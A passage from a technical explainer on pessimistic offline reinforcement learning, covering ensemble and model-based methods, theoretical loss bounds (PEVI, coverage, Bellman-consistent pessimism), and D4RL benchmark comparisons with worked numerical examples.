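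Their algorithm, MSG, uses independent targets and subtracts four or eight standard deviations. The table gives its scores on some of the maze tasks with a four-legged robot, next to published scores for CQL and IQL.

| Maze dataset | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 networks | MSG, 64 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| antmaze-umaze-diverse | 84.0 | 62.2 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
| antmaze-medium-play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
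| antmaze-large-play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| antmaze-large-diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

The MSG scores use the best settings for each dataset, which inflates them. Still, versions with shared targets, which differed from MSG by only two lines of code, failed completely on the medium and large mazes, whether they used four networks or 64.

The evidence from simpler walking tasks conflicts. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that training 64 networks on the shared lowest estimate hurt performance on 7 of 12 datasets, but An and colleagues got their best results with the same target. Shared targets can therefore work, at least on those robots, but success on one task doesn't guarantee success on another.

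Training with 64 independent networks ran at 11% of the speed of training with one. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried designs that need less computation because the networks share most of their coefficients, but these failed on the mazes under most settings.

### Learned simulators

Other methods apply the deduction to a learned simulator. They train an ensemble of networks to predict the next state, then train the policy on the predictions. The policy can try actions that aren't in the data, but it can also exploit the simulator's mistakes.

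*MOPO* (2020) builds on an earlier algorithm that trains a policy on a mixture of recorded and simulated steps. It cuts the simulated reward wherever the predictions are uncertain:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Each network outputs a prediction and a standard deviation, and *u* is the largest of those standard deviations. This means *u* can include randomness in the environment, which more data would not remove.

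*MOReL* (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2020) used a harsher rule that ends the simulated episode, usually with a large negative reward, when the policy enters a region where the networks disagree too much. Any policy's performance in this simulator is then approximately a lower bound on its performance in the real environment.

Suppose every simulated step earns 1 and λ is 1. MOPO's penalized reward is then 0.7 when *u* is 0.3 and −1 when *u* is 2. A policy trained with MOPO might still take three steps at −1 to reach a region worth 50. Under MOReL, if the disagreement on those steps exceeds the threshold, the episode ends at the first of them. MOReL's rule is safer if the simulator is badly wrong there, but it also excludes routes that would have worked.

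*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that both methods assume a known reward function. It proves a guarantee for a version of MOReL that learns the rewards too. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a program could combine MOPO's deduction, MOReL's early ending, and the policy update from COMBO, a successor to MOPO.

*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends simulated episodes in flagged regions, but with a reward of zero from then on. That deters the policy from entering those regions only if continuing the episode is worth more than zero. If the reward is negative at every step, the policy could learn to enter them to end the episode early.

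MOPO's scores were uneven in the comparison by Bai and colleagues. On medium-quality data from a simulated running robot, it scored 73, against 58 for PBRL. On expert data from three robots, it scored between 62 and 81, against 92 to 111 for PBRL. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also reports that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the dataset includes expert data, although well-calibrated uncertainty and a suitable λ should in theory produce only safe improvements.

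### When the networks agree and are wrong

All of these ensembles measure how much their networks' estimates differ, but networks trained on the same data can produce the same wrong estimate. Suppose a program trains ten tables of values, each with different random starting values, on the 21-arm dataset. Each poor arm has one sample, so all ten tables end up with that sample as the arm's value. The spread is zero, so the program deducts nothing and picks a wrong arm 99.9% of the time, as the greedy program does.

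The theorem by Ghasemipour and colleagues implies something similar for very wide networks. The spread in their formula depends on the networks' starting coefficients and on which state-action pairs the dataset contains, but not on the recorded rewards, so a run of lucky outcomes doesn't widen it. The formula 1/√(*n* + λ) avoids this problem by allowing for noise in the outcomes, but networks that fit identical targets won't reproduce that noise on their own. An ensemble can therefore reveal absent data and still miss the bias from a few unrepresentative records, both of which Fujimoto and colleagues listed as sources of extrapolation error.

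An ensemble can underestimate its uncertainty about actions missing from the data. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that their ensemble sometimes needed an additional CQL-style penalty when the dataset contained only expert behavior. They think the networks can't predict a realistic range of values for bad actions without having seen any. Such a penalty also helped on robots whose movements are chaotic, where small departures from the data are harmful.

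Small ensembles can also agree by chance. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, estimate uncertainty from just two Q-networks, which most offline algorithms already have. Their lower bound is the average of the two estimates minus half the gap between them, which equals the lower estimate. The method takes the action the policy would choose next, shifts it slightly in the direction that raises this bound, and uses the shifted action in training. They report that adding it improves TD3+BC and another existing method.

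If two networks have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10, their estimates fall within 2 points of each other about one time in nine. An optimizer that searches many actions for a high lower bound will tend to find these chance agreements. A higher bound doesn't always mean less uncertainty, although the method's convergence proof assumes it does. If the networks value the original action at 70 and 80 and the shifted action at 75 and 95, the bound rises from 70 to 75 while the disagreement doubles.

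## What does the theory of pessimism guarantee?

Count penalties and ensembles are both meant to lower an estimate until it is probably below the true value. If this works for every policy at once, a short proof shows that the learner can lose only a limited amount by choosing the policy whose lowered estimate is highest. Most of the theory concerns when the lowered estimates are valid lower bounds and how much data that takes.

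### A proof in two steps

Write J(π) for the true value of a policy π and L(π) for its score, the lowered estimate. Let π\* be the best policy and π̂ the one with the highest score. If L(π) ≤ J(π) for every policy, then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) - L(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) - L(\pi^*)$$

The first step holds because π̂'s score is no higher than its true value, and the second because no policy scores higher than π̂. So the loss is at most the gap between the best policy's true value and its score. If every score is an estimate minus a margin *b*, and every estimate is within *b* of the true value, that gap is at most 2*b*(π\*). Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, regard the argument as folklore and could not find an earlier paper that states it in this form.

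The only policy on the right-hand side is π\*. The estimate for a bad policy can be far off without affecting the bound, provided its score stays below its true value. The corresponding bound for a greedy learner is *b*(π\*) + *b*(π̂), and a greedy learner tends to pick policies with a large *b*.

In the 21-arm bandit with a deduction of 3/√*n*, the good arm's deduction is 0.095. If the poor arms' scores are all valid and the good arm's average is no more than 0.095 too low, the loss is at most 0.19. Picking any wrong arm gives a loss of 0.5, so the program must have picked the good one. Both conditions hold in about 97% of datasets. The actual error rate is only about 0.7%, because a poor arm wins only if its single sample exceeds 3.4.

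The bad arms still matter through their number, since each is another chance for a score to be invalid. With 1,000 poor arms instead of twenty, the same deduction gives a wrong choice 28% of the time. For *k* arms, Xiao and colleagues use a deduction of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

which grows slowly with *k*. At δ = 0.05 it is about 3.5/√*n* for 21 arms and 4.5/√*n* for 1,001, and the larger deduction brings the error rate with 1,000 poor arms below 0.1%.

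The bound is weak when the data cover the best policy poorly. In the two-drug record, the margins were 0.043 for the old drug and 0.43 for the new one. The loss is at most 0.086 if the old drug is better, but the bound rises to 0.86 if the new one is, which is very loose on a scale from 0 to 1. But the proof works with any policy in place of π\*, so the chosen treatment is at most 0.086 worse than the old drug, whichever drug is better.

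### Spurious correlation and intrinsic uncertainty

In a task with many steps, the scores have to account for errors that bootstrapping carries backwards. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, began by splitting the loss of any learned policy into three parts. They considered tasks with *H* steps and no discounting, where the program keeps estimates Q̂ and V̂ for each step *h*. The error of an estimate is the true average of its target minus the estimate:

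$$\iota_h(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_h + \hat V_{h+1}(s')\big] - \hat Q_h(s,a)$$

It is negative when the estimate is too high. The loss is then exactly

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{-\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h]}_{\text{spurious correlation}} + \underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\iota_h]}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\hat Q_h(s_h,\pi^*) - \hat Q_h(s_h,\hat\pi)\big]}_{\text{optimization error}}$$

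The expectations average over the states and actions that each policy would actually visit. Suppose the greedy program in the 21-arm bandit picks an arm whose single sample was 1.87 but whose true value is 0. Suppose also that the good arm's estimate equals its true value of 0.5. The spurious correlation is then 1.87, the intrinsic uncertainty is 0, and the optimization error is 0.5 − 1.87, or −1.37. They add up to 0.5, the loss from choosing the wrong arm.

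The spurious correlation is large because the same dataset determines both the errors and the policy. If someone had fixed the policy before seeing the data, unbiased errors would average to zero. The intrinsic uncertainty doesn't have this problem, because the best policy depends only on the environment. The optimization error is never positive if the program always takes the action with the highest estimate.

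Subtracting 3/√*n* from each score changes the first two terms. The program now picks the good arm, whose score is 0.405. The spurious correlation becomes −0.095 and the intrinsic uncertainty is 0.095, so the loss is zero.

### Pessimistic value iteration

The algorithm that Jin and colleagues built on this split, pessimistic value iteration or PEVI, works backwards from the end of the task:

1. Set the value after the last step to 0, since no reward remains.
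2. For the current step, use the data to estimate the average of *r* + V̂(*s′*) for every state and action, and compute a margin Γ(*s*, *a*) for each estimate.
3. Subtract the margin.
4. Raise any negative result to 0, and lower any result above the number of steps left to that number. With rewards between 0 and 1, no true value can lie outside this range.
5. In each state, choose the action with the highest result, and use that result as the state's value when repeating steps 2 to 5 one step earlier.

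In a two-step task with invented numbers, one action in state X at the last step has an average reward of 0.8 with a margin of 0.1, and another has 0.9 with a margin of 0.6. PEVI picks the first action and gives X a value of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. State Y has a single record, with a reward of 1 and a margin of 1, so its value is 1 − 1 = 0.

At the first step, one action earns 0.5 on average and leads to X, with a margin of 0.2. Another earns 0.9 and leads to Y, with a margin of 0.1. PEVI adds its value for the next state, 0.7 for X and 0 for Y, and subtracts the margin. The scores are 0.5 + 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.0 and 0.9 + 0 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it chooses the action that leads to X. Without any deductions, the totals would be 1.4 and 1.9, and the program would choose Y because of a single record.

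Theorem 4.2 requires a margin that Jin and colleagues call a ξ-uncertainty quantifier. With probability at least 1 − ξ, every estimate in step 2 must be within Γ of the true average, for all states, actions and steps at once. When that holds,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

The margin makes every Q̂ at most the true average of its target, so the spurious correlation can't be positive. It also leaves no Q̂ more than 2Γ below that average, which limits the intrinsic uncertainty. The bound on the loss adds up these 2Γ terms only over states and actions that the best policy visits. If the margin is 0.1 at each of ten steps along the best policy's path, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10, however large the margins are elsewhere. The learned policy can therefore do much better than the people who produced the data, as long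 as they sometimes chose the right actions.

### What must hold

Jin and colleagues call the guarantee for one version of PEVI "assumption-free" because it assumes nothing about coverage, but it still requires three other conditions.

Rewards must lie within a known range, which can be rescaled to between 0 and 1. The limits in step 4 and the usual formulas for the margin both rely on this, so a catastrophic loss outside that range would invalidate them.

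The data must also come from the environment in which the policy will act. Given the recorded state and action, the reward and next state must follow that environment's true probabilities. Jin and colleagues do not restrict how the data collector chose the actions. The choices could even be adversarial, or come from a program that was improving as it collected the data. But confounding in hospital records can violate the condition on rewards and next states, and more records would then shrink the margin around a wrong estimate.

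Finally, the margin has to be valid, which is hard to establish for neural networks. The spread of an ensemble's estimates isn't automatically a valid margin, because the networks can all produce similar wrong values.

### The linear case

Jin and colleagues constructed a valid margin for *linear* environments. Each state-action pair has a known list of *d* features, written φ(*s*, *a*), and both the average reward and the transition probabilities are linear in those features. PEVI then estimates the averages by a regularized linear regression, and its margin is

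$$\Gamma(s,a) = \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)}, \qquad \Lambda = I + \sum_{\text{records}}\phi\,\phi^{\top}$$

If every state-action pair has its own feature, the square root becomes 1/√(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of records of that pair at that step. With shared features, a pair can have a small margin without any records of its own. Suppose the data contain 99 records with features (1, 0, 0) and 99 with (0, 1, 0). An unrecorded action with features (0.6, 0.8, 0) gets a margin of 0.1β, the same as the recorded ones, because its value is a known combination of theirs. An action with features (0, 0, 1) gets the full β. Extrapolating from recorded actions to unrecorded ones in this way is safe only if the environment is linear in the features.

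In Bayesian terms, a small margin is roughly proportional to the square root of the information that one more record of the same pair would provide.

If the data cover the best policy's path well, the loss falls in proportion to 1/√*K*, where *K* is the number of recorded episodes. Theorem 4.7 shows that no algorithm can guarantee much better. For any algorithm, there is a linear environment and a dataset on which the expected value of its loss divided by the summed square roots along the best policy's path is at least a fixed constant. PEVI's upper bound has the same form but is larger by a factor of order β.

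That factor is large. In the theorem, β is proportional to *dH* times a logarithmic factor. A table with 60 states and two actions has 120 features, so over ten days *dH* is 1,200. Even with the constant and the logarithm set to 1, a state-action pair would need about 1.4 million records to bring its margin down to 1, on a scale that ends at 10. Jin and colleagues reduced *d* to √*d* by using separate parts of the data for separate steps, which leaves fewer records for each step. "Minimax optimal" here means that the bound depends on the data in the right way, up to factors like these.

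### Covering one good policy

The bound for PEVI uses margins that depend on the particular dataset. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, asked how many records a learner needs, given how well the data cover the best policy. Their measure of coverage is the ratio from the two-drug record, which they write as

$$C^{\pi} = \max_{s,a}\, \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

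Here *d*^π is the discounted share of time that policy π spends on each state-action pair, and μ is that pair's share of the data. *Single-policy coverage* means that the largest ratio of *d*^π to μ is finite for one good policy, usually the best one, whose largest ratio is written C\*. Older theory generally required this ratio to be bounded for all policies. In the 21-arm bandit, C\* is 1.02, but the bound for all policies is 1,020 because each poor arm makes up only 1/1,020 of the data.

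In long tasks, covering every policy can be impossible. Jiang and Xie give the example of a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different state. With two actions and 20 steps there are about a million paths, so for any dataset, some policy follows a path at least a million times as often as that path appears in the data, even though it is easy to cover any single path well.

For bandits with rewards between 0 and 1, Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that a pessimistic learner's expected loss is at most of order

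$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*\ln(2N|A|)}{N}}$$

with *N* records and |A| arms. A greedy learner has no such guarantee. For every *N* from 500 up, there is a bandit where at least 91% of the data come from the best arm and greedy still loses almost 0.3 on average.

Suppose the sampling probabilities for the two-drug record match the observed shares. If the old drug is better, C\* is 1.01, and a version of the theorem with explicit constants limits the loss to 0.13 with 90% probability. If the new drug is better, C\* is 101, and the theorem guarantees nothing with fewer than about 2,400 patients.

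### Between imitation and exploration

If C\* is 1, all the data come from the best policy, and copying its actions works well. Rashidinejad and colleagues wanted a single algorithm that does as well as copying on such data and still works when C\* is large, without any input indicating which case applies.

In a bandit with *S* states, where patients differ but each receives one treatment, pessimism achieves this. Apart from constants and logarithms, its loss and the best possible worst-case loss are both

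$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{N}} + \frac{S}{N}$$

With 60 states and 10,000 records, this bound on the loss is 0.006 at C\* = 1, about 0.03 at 1.1 and 0.08 at 2. The term S/*N* accounts for states where the best action never appears in the data. When C\* is 1, only this term remains, so ten times as much data cuts the bound to a tenth. At C\* = 2, cutting it to a tenth takes almost a hundred times as much data.

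Choosing the most common action in each state can fail even when the data are nearly expert. Suppose 40% of future patients will be in state A and 60% in state B. In the data, 27% of the records show the correct treatment in A, 33% show the wrong treatment in A and 40% show the correct treatment in B. C\* is only 1.5, but the most common treatment in A is the wrong one, and more data of the same kind won't change that. A pessimistic learner eventually chooses the correct treatment because it also uses the outcomes.

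With only one state, by contrast, if C\* is below 2, the best arm makes up more than half of the data, so picking the most common arm fails with a probability that shrinks exponentially in *N*. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that no setting of their pessimistic rule can match this rate and still perform optimally when C\* is large.

For tasks with many steps, they analyzed a discounted version of pessimistic value iteration. The upper bound on its loss and the lower bound for any algorithm are, again without constants and logarithms,

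$$\text{upper: } \sqrt{\frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^5 N}} \qquad\qquad \text{lower: } \sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{(1-\gamma)^3 N}} + \frac{S}{(1-\gamma)^2 N}$$

The difference is large in practice. With 60 states, C\* = 2 and γ = 0.99, the lower bound allows a loss of at most 10, on a scale from 0 to 100, with about 715,000 records, but the upper bound guarantees it only with 12 billion. Rashidinejad and colleagues expected that basing the margin on the observed variance of outcomes instead of their full range, and reducing the variance of the estimates, would close most of the gap. They also proved a faster rate, proportional to 1/*N*, for data that come almost entirely from the best policy. When slightly less of the data comes from that policy, they could only conjecture that pessimism is optimal, with support from a worked three-step example.

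### When there are too many states to count

All the bounds in the previous part grow with the number of states, so they are useless for a robot whose state never repeats. The theory for large problems instead starts from a class 𝓕 of candidate value functions, such as all the functions a given formula can produce.

One way to be pessimistic is to estimate each policy's value and subtract an error bound based on the policy's coverage. In a bandit, each arm's coverage is easy to calculate from the data. Jiang and Xie point out that coverage is harder to determine in a task with many steps, because it depends on which states the new policy would reach, and the learner doesn't know that.

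*Bellman-consistent pessimism*, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2021, does not require knowing the coverage. For each policy, the learner keeps every function in 𝓕 that is nearly consistent with the data, meaning that its value for each recorded pair is close to the average of *r* + γ times its own value for the next state. The learner scores each policy by the lowest starting value among the functions it kept for that policy, then picks the policy with the highest score.

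Suppose three functions assign a policy starting values of 90, 70 and 40, and the data rule out the one that gives 40. The policy's score is 70. For another policy, functions that give 95 and 30 both survive, because the data contain few of its actions and can't tell them apart. Its score is 30, so the learner prefers the first policy. The true value function is consistent with the data, so with high probability it remains in the set, and the lowest value in the set can't exceed the true value. The two-step proof then gives, for any policy π that the data cover,

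$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi}\,\ln(|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where V_max is the largest possible total reward, Π is the set of policies the learner considers, and *n* is the number of records. The number of states doesn't appear, and the number of candidate functions enters only through a logarithm.

Squared error alone is an unreliable test of consistency because it can be large even when the values are correct. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to states worth 100 and 0, and ignore discounting. The action's correct value is 50, but its squared difference from each outcome is 2,500. A function that wrongly values both states at 50 would have no error and would score better. Subtracting the smallest squared error that any function in the class can achieve when predicting the same outcomes corrects for this. The correction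 is accurate only if the class contains a good enough predictor.

This leads to the main extra assumption, *Bellman completeness*. If we replace each value of any function in the class with the average of *r* + γ times the next state's value, the class must also contain the result. The theorem requires this for the policy π in the bound. For every other policy, the class only has to contain that policy's true value function.

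Some methods can fail even when the function class contains the true value function. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in which repeated regression diverges even with infinite data and such a class. A small example has two states with no choices and no rewards. The first state leads to the second, and the second leads to itself. The true values are 0, and the class assigns *w* to the first state and 2*w* to the second, so *w* = 0 is correct.

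If *w* starts at some other value, the target for both states is γ × 2*w*. The class can't assign the same nonzero value to both, so the regression's best fit is a new *w* of 1.2γ*w*. At γ = 0.99, each round multiplies *w* by 1.188, and an initial value of 1 grows to about 30 million after 100 rounds. Coverage is perfect here and no policy is choosing actions, so the failure comes entirely from the lack of completeness.

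Using a larger class doesn't reliably help. In ordinary prediction, adding functions to a class can't make its best approximation worse. Here, the class must also contain the update of each added function, so adding functions can make the violation worse.

One can avoid these assumptions by reweighting whole recorded episodes according to how likely the new policy is to produce them. But if the behavior policy chose randomly between two actions at each step and the new policy is deterministic, a matching 20-step episode gets a weight of about a million and all others get zero. The amount of data required then grows exponentially with the number of steps.

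Even with the right assumptions, searching every policy and every function is impractical. In 2021, Xie and colleagues also proposed an algorithm, PSPI, that starts with a random policy and alternates two steps. It finds the most pessimistic consistent function for the current policy, then shifts probability towards actions to which this function assigns high values. At the end, it draws one of the intermediate policies at random for each new episode. The search is efficient for linear functions. For neural networks, Jiang and Xie consider it less clear whether anyone can solve the underlying optimization problem, which involves both a minimum and a maximum.

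### Could greed or optimism do as well?

These results assume that the data cover a good policy, or they give a bound that depends on how well they do. Xiao and colleagues dropped that condition and found that pessimism loses its special status. They studied bandits with known sample counts *n*ᵢ, average rewards between 0 and 1, and a rule that picks the arm with the highest

$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

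where μ̂ᵢ is the observed average. A negative α is pessimistic, zero is greedy, and a positive α is optimistic, which means that it favors arms *because* little is known about them. Optimism makes sense in online learning, where trying an uncertain arm yields information. In offline learning it seems perverse.

For any α in a suitable range around zero, the worst-case loss is at most of order √(ln(*k*/δ)/*n*_min), where *n*_min is the number of samples of the least-sampled arm. No algorithm can achieve a worst-case loss of lower order than 1/√*n*_min, so the pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules are all minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Any rule does worst when the best arm might be among the least sampled.

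We can see this by reversing the 21-arm bandit, so that the well-sampled arm has a true value of 0 and the twenty others have 0.5. The table shows how often each rule picks a wrong arm for α = −3, 0 and 3.

| Rule | Well-sampled arm is best | Well-sampled arm is worst |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.7% | 85% |
| Greedy | 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| Optimistic | nearly 100% | under 0.1% |

This is consistent with the theorems for pessimism. C\* is 1.02 in the first column and 1,020 in the second, and Rashidinejad and colleagues compare algorithms only on problems with the same limit on C\*. In their lower bound, Jin and colleagues likewise measure the loss relative to the uncertainty along the best policy's path.

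To see whether problems that favor pessimism are more common than those that favor optimism, Xiao and colleagues compared their upper bounds for the two rules. They supposed that the data contain very many samples of a random subset of the arms and one sample of each of the others. With two arms and one of them well sampled, the pessimistic bound is better at least half the time. With ten arms and five of them well sampled, it is better at least 99.6% of the time. Pessimism does well if even one good arm is well sampled, whereas all the worse arms must be well sampled for optimism to do well. Simulations of the actual losses showed the same trend and confirmed that optimism does better when the good arms are poorly sampled.

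Xiao and colleagues then showed that no rule comes close to the best possible performance on every individual problem. Take two arms whose values differ by 0.4, with 100 samples each and noise of standard deviation 1. A neutral rule picks the wrong arm 0.23% of the time. A rule that picks the first arm unless its sample mean trails by more than 0.1 errs only 0.02% of the time if the first arm is better, but 1.7% of the time if it is worse. Favoring an arm therefore helps only if that arm is better, which nobody knows in advance. With 400 samples each and a margin of 0.05, the neutral rule errs 78 times as often as a rule that favors the better arm. But the neutral rule then errs less than once in 100 million datasets, so although the theorem rules out a universally best algorithm, the differences it relies on can be too small to matter.

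A learner could also aim to minimize its worst-case regret instead of maximizing its guaranteed reward. Suppose one arm is known to be worth 0.5 and another could be worth anything from 0 to 1. Pessimism takes the known arm, but either arm could turn out to be worth 0.5 less than the other. Jiang and Xie point out that randomizing in such cases halves the worst-case expected regret, here to 0.25 if the learner picks each arm with equal probability. A learner that needs a reliable minimum would still take the known arm.

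The criterion that Xiao and colleagues found to favor pessimism divides the loss on each problem by how hard it would be to estimate the best arm's value if we knew which arm was best. Missing a good arm therefore counts for less when the data barely cover it. By this measure, pessimism is within a logarithmic factor of optimal on every problem, while the ratios for greedy and optimistic rules can grow without limit.

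The average error of the best arm's sample mean is a simple proxy for that difficulty. In the original 21-arm bandit, this error is 0.025 and the greedy rule's loss is 0.5, a ratio of loss to error of 20. With 100,000 samples of the good arm, the ratio would be about 200. The pessimistic rule's ratio is 0.13 in the original bandit and 0.53 in the reversed one, where its loss is much larger but the best arm's value is also much harder to estimate.

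This criterion is close to the quantity in the two-step proof, so we would expect pessimism to do well on it. Xiao and colleagues call the result a characterization of pessimism and claim only that pessimism helps when the data are informative about the best option. Hospital data probably are if doctors usually choose sensible treatments. They are less likely to be if the best treatment is new, or if habit or cost kept doctors from using it.

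## How well do these methods work, and what does pessimism cost?

Theoretical bounds are usually too loose to predict how well a method will do on a particular task, so researchers compare methods on benchmarks. The most common is D4RL, which scales scores so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

### What the benchmarks measure

Most comparisons use three groups of D4RL tasks. In the first, simple simulated robots run or hop, and the data come from policies that range from random to expert. In the second, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. It earns a reward only when it arrives, so the program has to combine parts of recorded routes. In the third, a robot hand turns a pen, opens a door, swings a hammer or moves an object.

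*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* introduced a method called PARS in 2025 and compared it with ten older methods on 28 datasets. The table shows some of the average scores. Most of the scores for the older methods come from their original papers.

| Method | Walking robots (12 datasets) | Mazes (8) | Robot hand (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL (2020) | 60.8 | 40.8 | 54.0 |
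| TD3+BC (2021) | 58.2 | 20.5 | 64.7 |
| IQL (2021) | 59.9 | 50.7 | 69.3 |
| SAC-N (2021) | 76.3 | 0.0 | 22.0 |
| EDAC (2021) | 76.0 | 0.0 | 35.4 |
| ReBRAC (2023) | 71.0 | 60.6 | 75.0 |
| PARS (2025) | 77.3 | 81.6 | 79.9 |

The ensemble methods SAC-N and EDAC score near the top on walking-robot tasks but zero in every maze. MSG, another ensemble method, trains each network on its own targets and averaged 60.6 in the mazes.

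The best methods now score about the same on the walking tasks. PARS scored only one point more than SAC-N four years earlier. Most of its remaining shortfall comes from the three datasets of random behavior, and it averaged 94 on the other nine. The robot-hand average is also misleading, because it combines very different scores. PARS scored above 100 on all four tasks with expert data, but on the "cloned" datasets it scored 108 with the pen and between 1 and 23 on the other three tasks. Among the mazes, only the largest still left much room for improvement in 2025, with PARS scoring 66 and 51.

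OGBench is a newer and harder collection. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) used its most difficult goal-reaching tasks in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*. A robot arm rearranges several cubes or presses buttons to solve a puzzle, and a humanoid robot crosses a giant maze. The recorded behavior is aimless and includes no rewards, and the program must learn to reach any goal state it is given. Park and colleagues knew of no offline method that had reached more than a few of the test goals using the original datasets.

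All these tasks use simulated robots, and the walking and maze data include every input to the behavior policy. High scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the methods would handle confounding in hospital records.

### Simple methods with good settings

New algorithms often include changes unrelated to their main idea. In *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) added several such changes to TD3+BC to create ReBRAC, which has deeper networks, layer normalization, larger batches on the walking tasks and a higher discount factor in the mazes. It also penalizes distance from the data in both the policy and the training target, with a separate weight for each.

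Tarasov and colleagues also retuned TD3+BC and IQL, so that ReBRAC wouldn't score higher just because it had better settings. They chose settings using four random seeds and reported scores from ten new ones. On 18 walking datasets, ReBRAC averaged 81, compared with 73 for IQL and 70 for TD3+BC. An and colleagues had reported 85 for EDAC in 2021, but EDAC used far larger ensembles on some tasks. On six mazes, ReBRAC averaged 77, IQL 58 and TD3+BC 29.

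They then removed the changes one at a time. Without layer normalization, the average over all tasks fell from 72 to 38, and the maze score fell to zero. Lowering the discount factor in the mazes from 0.999 to the usual 0.99 cut the maze score from 75 to 21. The drop makes sense when goals are distant, because a reward 500 steps away keeps 61% of its value at 0.999 and less than 1% at 0.99.

Removing ReBRAC's penalty on the policy cut its overall average from 72 to 11, but removing the one in the training target lowered it by less than a point. Keeping the policy near the data was therefore essential, and the extra pessimism in the values hardly mattered. No single change brought tuned TD3+BC up to ReBRAC's level. The most helpful one raised its average from 58 to 62.

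### Choosing how pessimistic to be

Tarasov and colleagues chose the penalty weights by running policies in the simulator, and the PARS experiments tried about ten combinations of settings. Offline reinforcement learning is supposed to make such trials unnecessary.

To show how much trials in the real environment help, Tarasov and colleagues calculated the expected score from training policies with randomly chosen settings, testing a given number of them and keeping the best.

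| Tasks | Method | 1 policy | 2 policies | 10 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots | IQL | 65.0 | 69.9 | 73.6 |
| Walking robots | ReBRAC | 62.0 | 70.6 | 75.6 |
| Mazes | IQL | 29.8 | 38.0 | 53.2 |
| Mazes | ReBRAC | 67.9 | 73.6 | 79.9 |
| Robot hand | IQL | 53.1 | 53.5 | 54.1 |
| Robot hand | ReBRAC | 44.1 | 53.2 | 58.6 |

ReBRAC is better than IQL in all three groups with ten trials, but IQL is better in two of them with only one trial. A hospital that can deploy only one policy might reasonably prefer a method that works with most settings over one whose best setting scores higher.

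The program's own estimates can't replace the trials, because a smaller α in CQL tends to give higher estimated values simply by deducting less. Choosing the setting with the highest estimate would therefore favor the least pessimistic one. For count penalties, the theory does supply a strength, but it can exceed the whole range of possible values, as it does in Buckman and colleagues' formula.

### Values, policies and unfamiliar states

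Most of the methods so far try to improve the Q-values. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested whether performance is usually limited by poor Q-values, by a failure to turn good Q-values into a good policy, or by a policy that acts badly in states the data don't contain.

The experiment used methods that finish learning the values before training the policy, so the amount of data could be varied separately for each stage. If more data for the values raises the score and more data for the policy doesn't, the values are the bottleneck. The experiment covered eight environments, three ways of learning values and three ways of deriving a policy, in 15,488 training runs.

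How the policy was derived often mattered more than how the values were learned. One method copied recorded actions with extra weight on the good ones, as IQL does. Another maximized the Q-value directly with a penalty for leaving the data, much as TD3+BC does. Direct maximization did better than weighted copying, or about as well, in 15 of 16 settings. On exploratory data from a simulated walker, it scored 191 and weighted copying scored 99, with both using the same values learned by IQL.

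Weighted copying can only blend recorded actions, whereas direct maximization can move somewhat beyond them. The weights can also become so uneven that a few records dominate training. An action with weight *e*¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight *e*².

To study unfamiliar states, Park and colleagues trained IQL offline on six D4RL tasks and then continued training it online. They measured how far its actions were from an expert's in three sets of states: the training data, held-out data of the same kind, and the states the policy itself visited. In many of the tasks, online training reduced the distance only in the states the policy visited. Apparently the offline policy was already about as good as it would get on familiar states, and its mistakes came from states it reached after deployment.

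They therefore recommend collecting varied data, especially around the states a good policy would visit, even if many of the actions are poor. In their tests, data from an expert with added noise often worked better than cleaner expert data. They also improved IQL on many tasks by shifting each action slightly towards a higher Q-value at deployment. This makes the policy less cautious, so it can help only if the Q-values near the chosen action are reliable.

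These results used settings tuned separately for each combination of data sizes, which a purely offline learner couldn't do. One exception was a large maze with sparse rewards, where the method of learning the values mattered more.

### A billion steps of data

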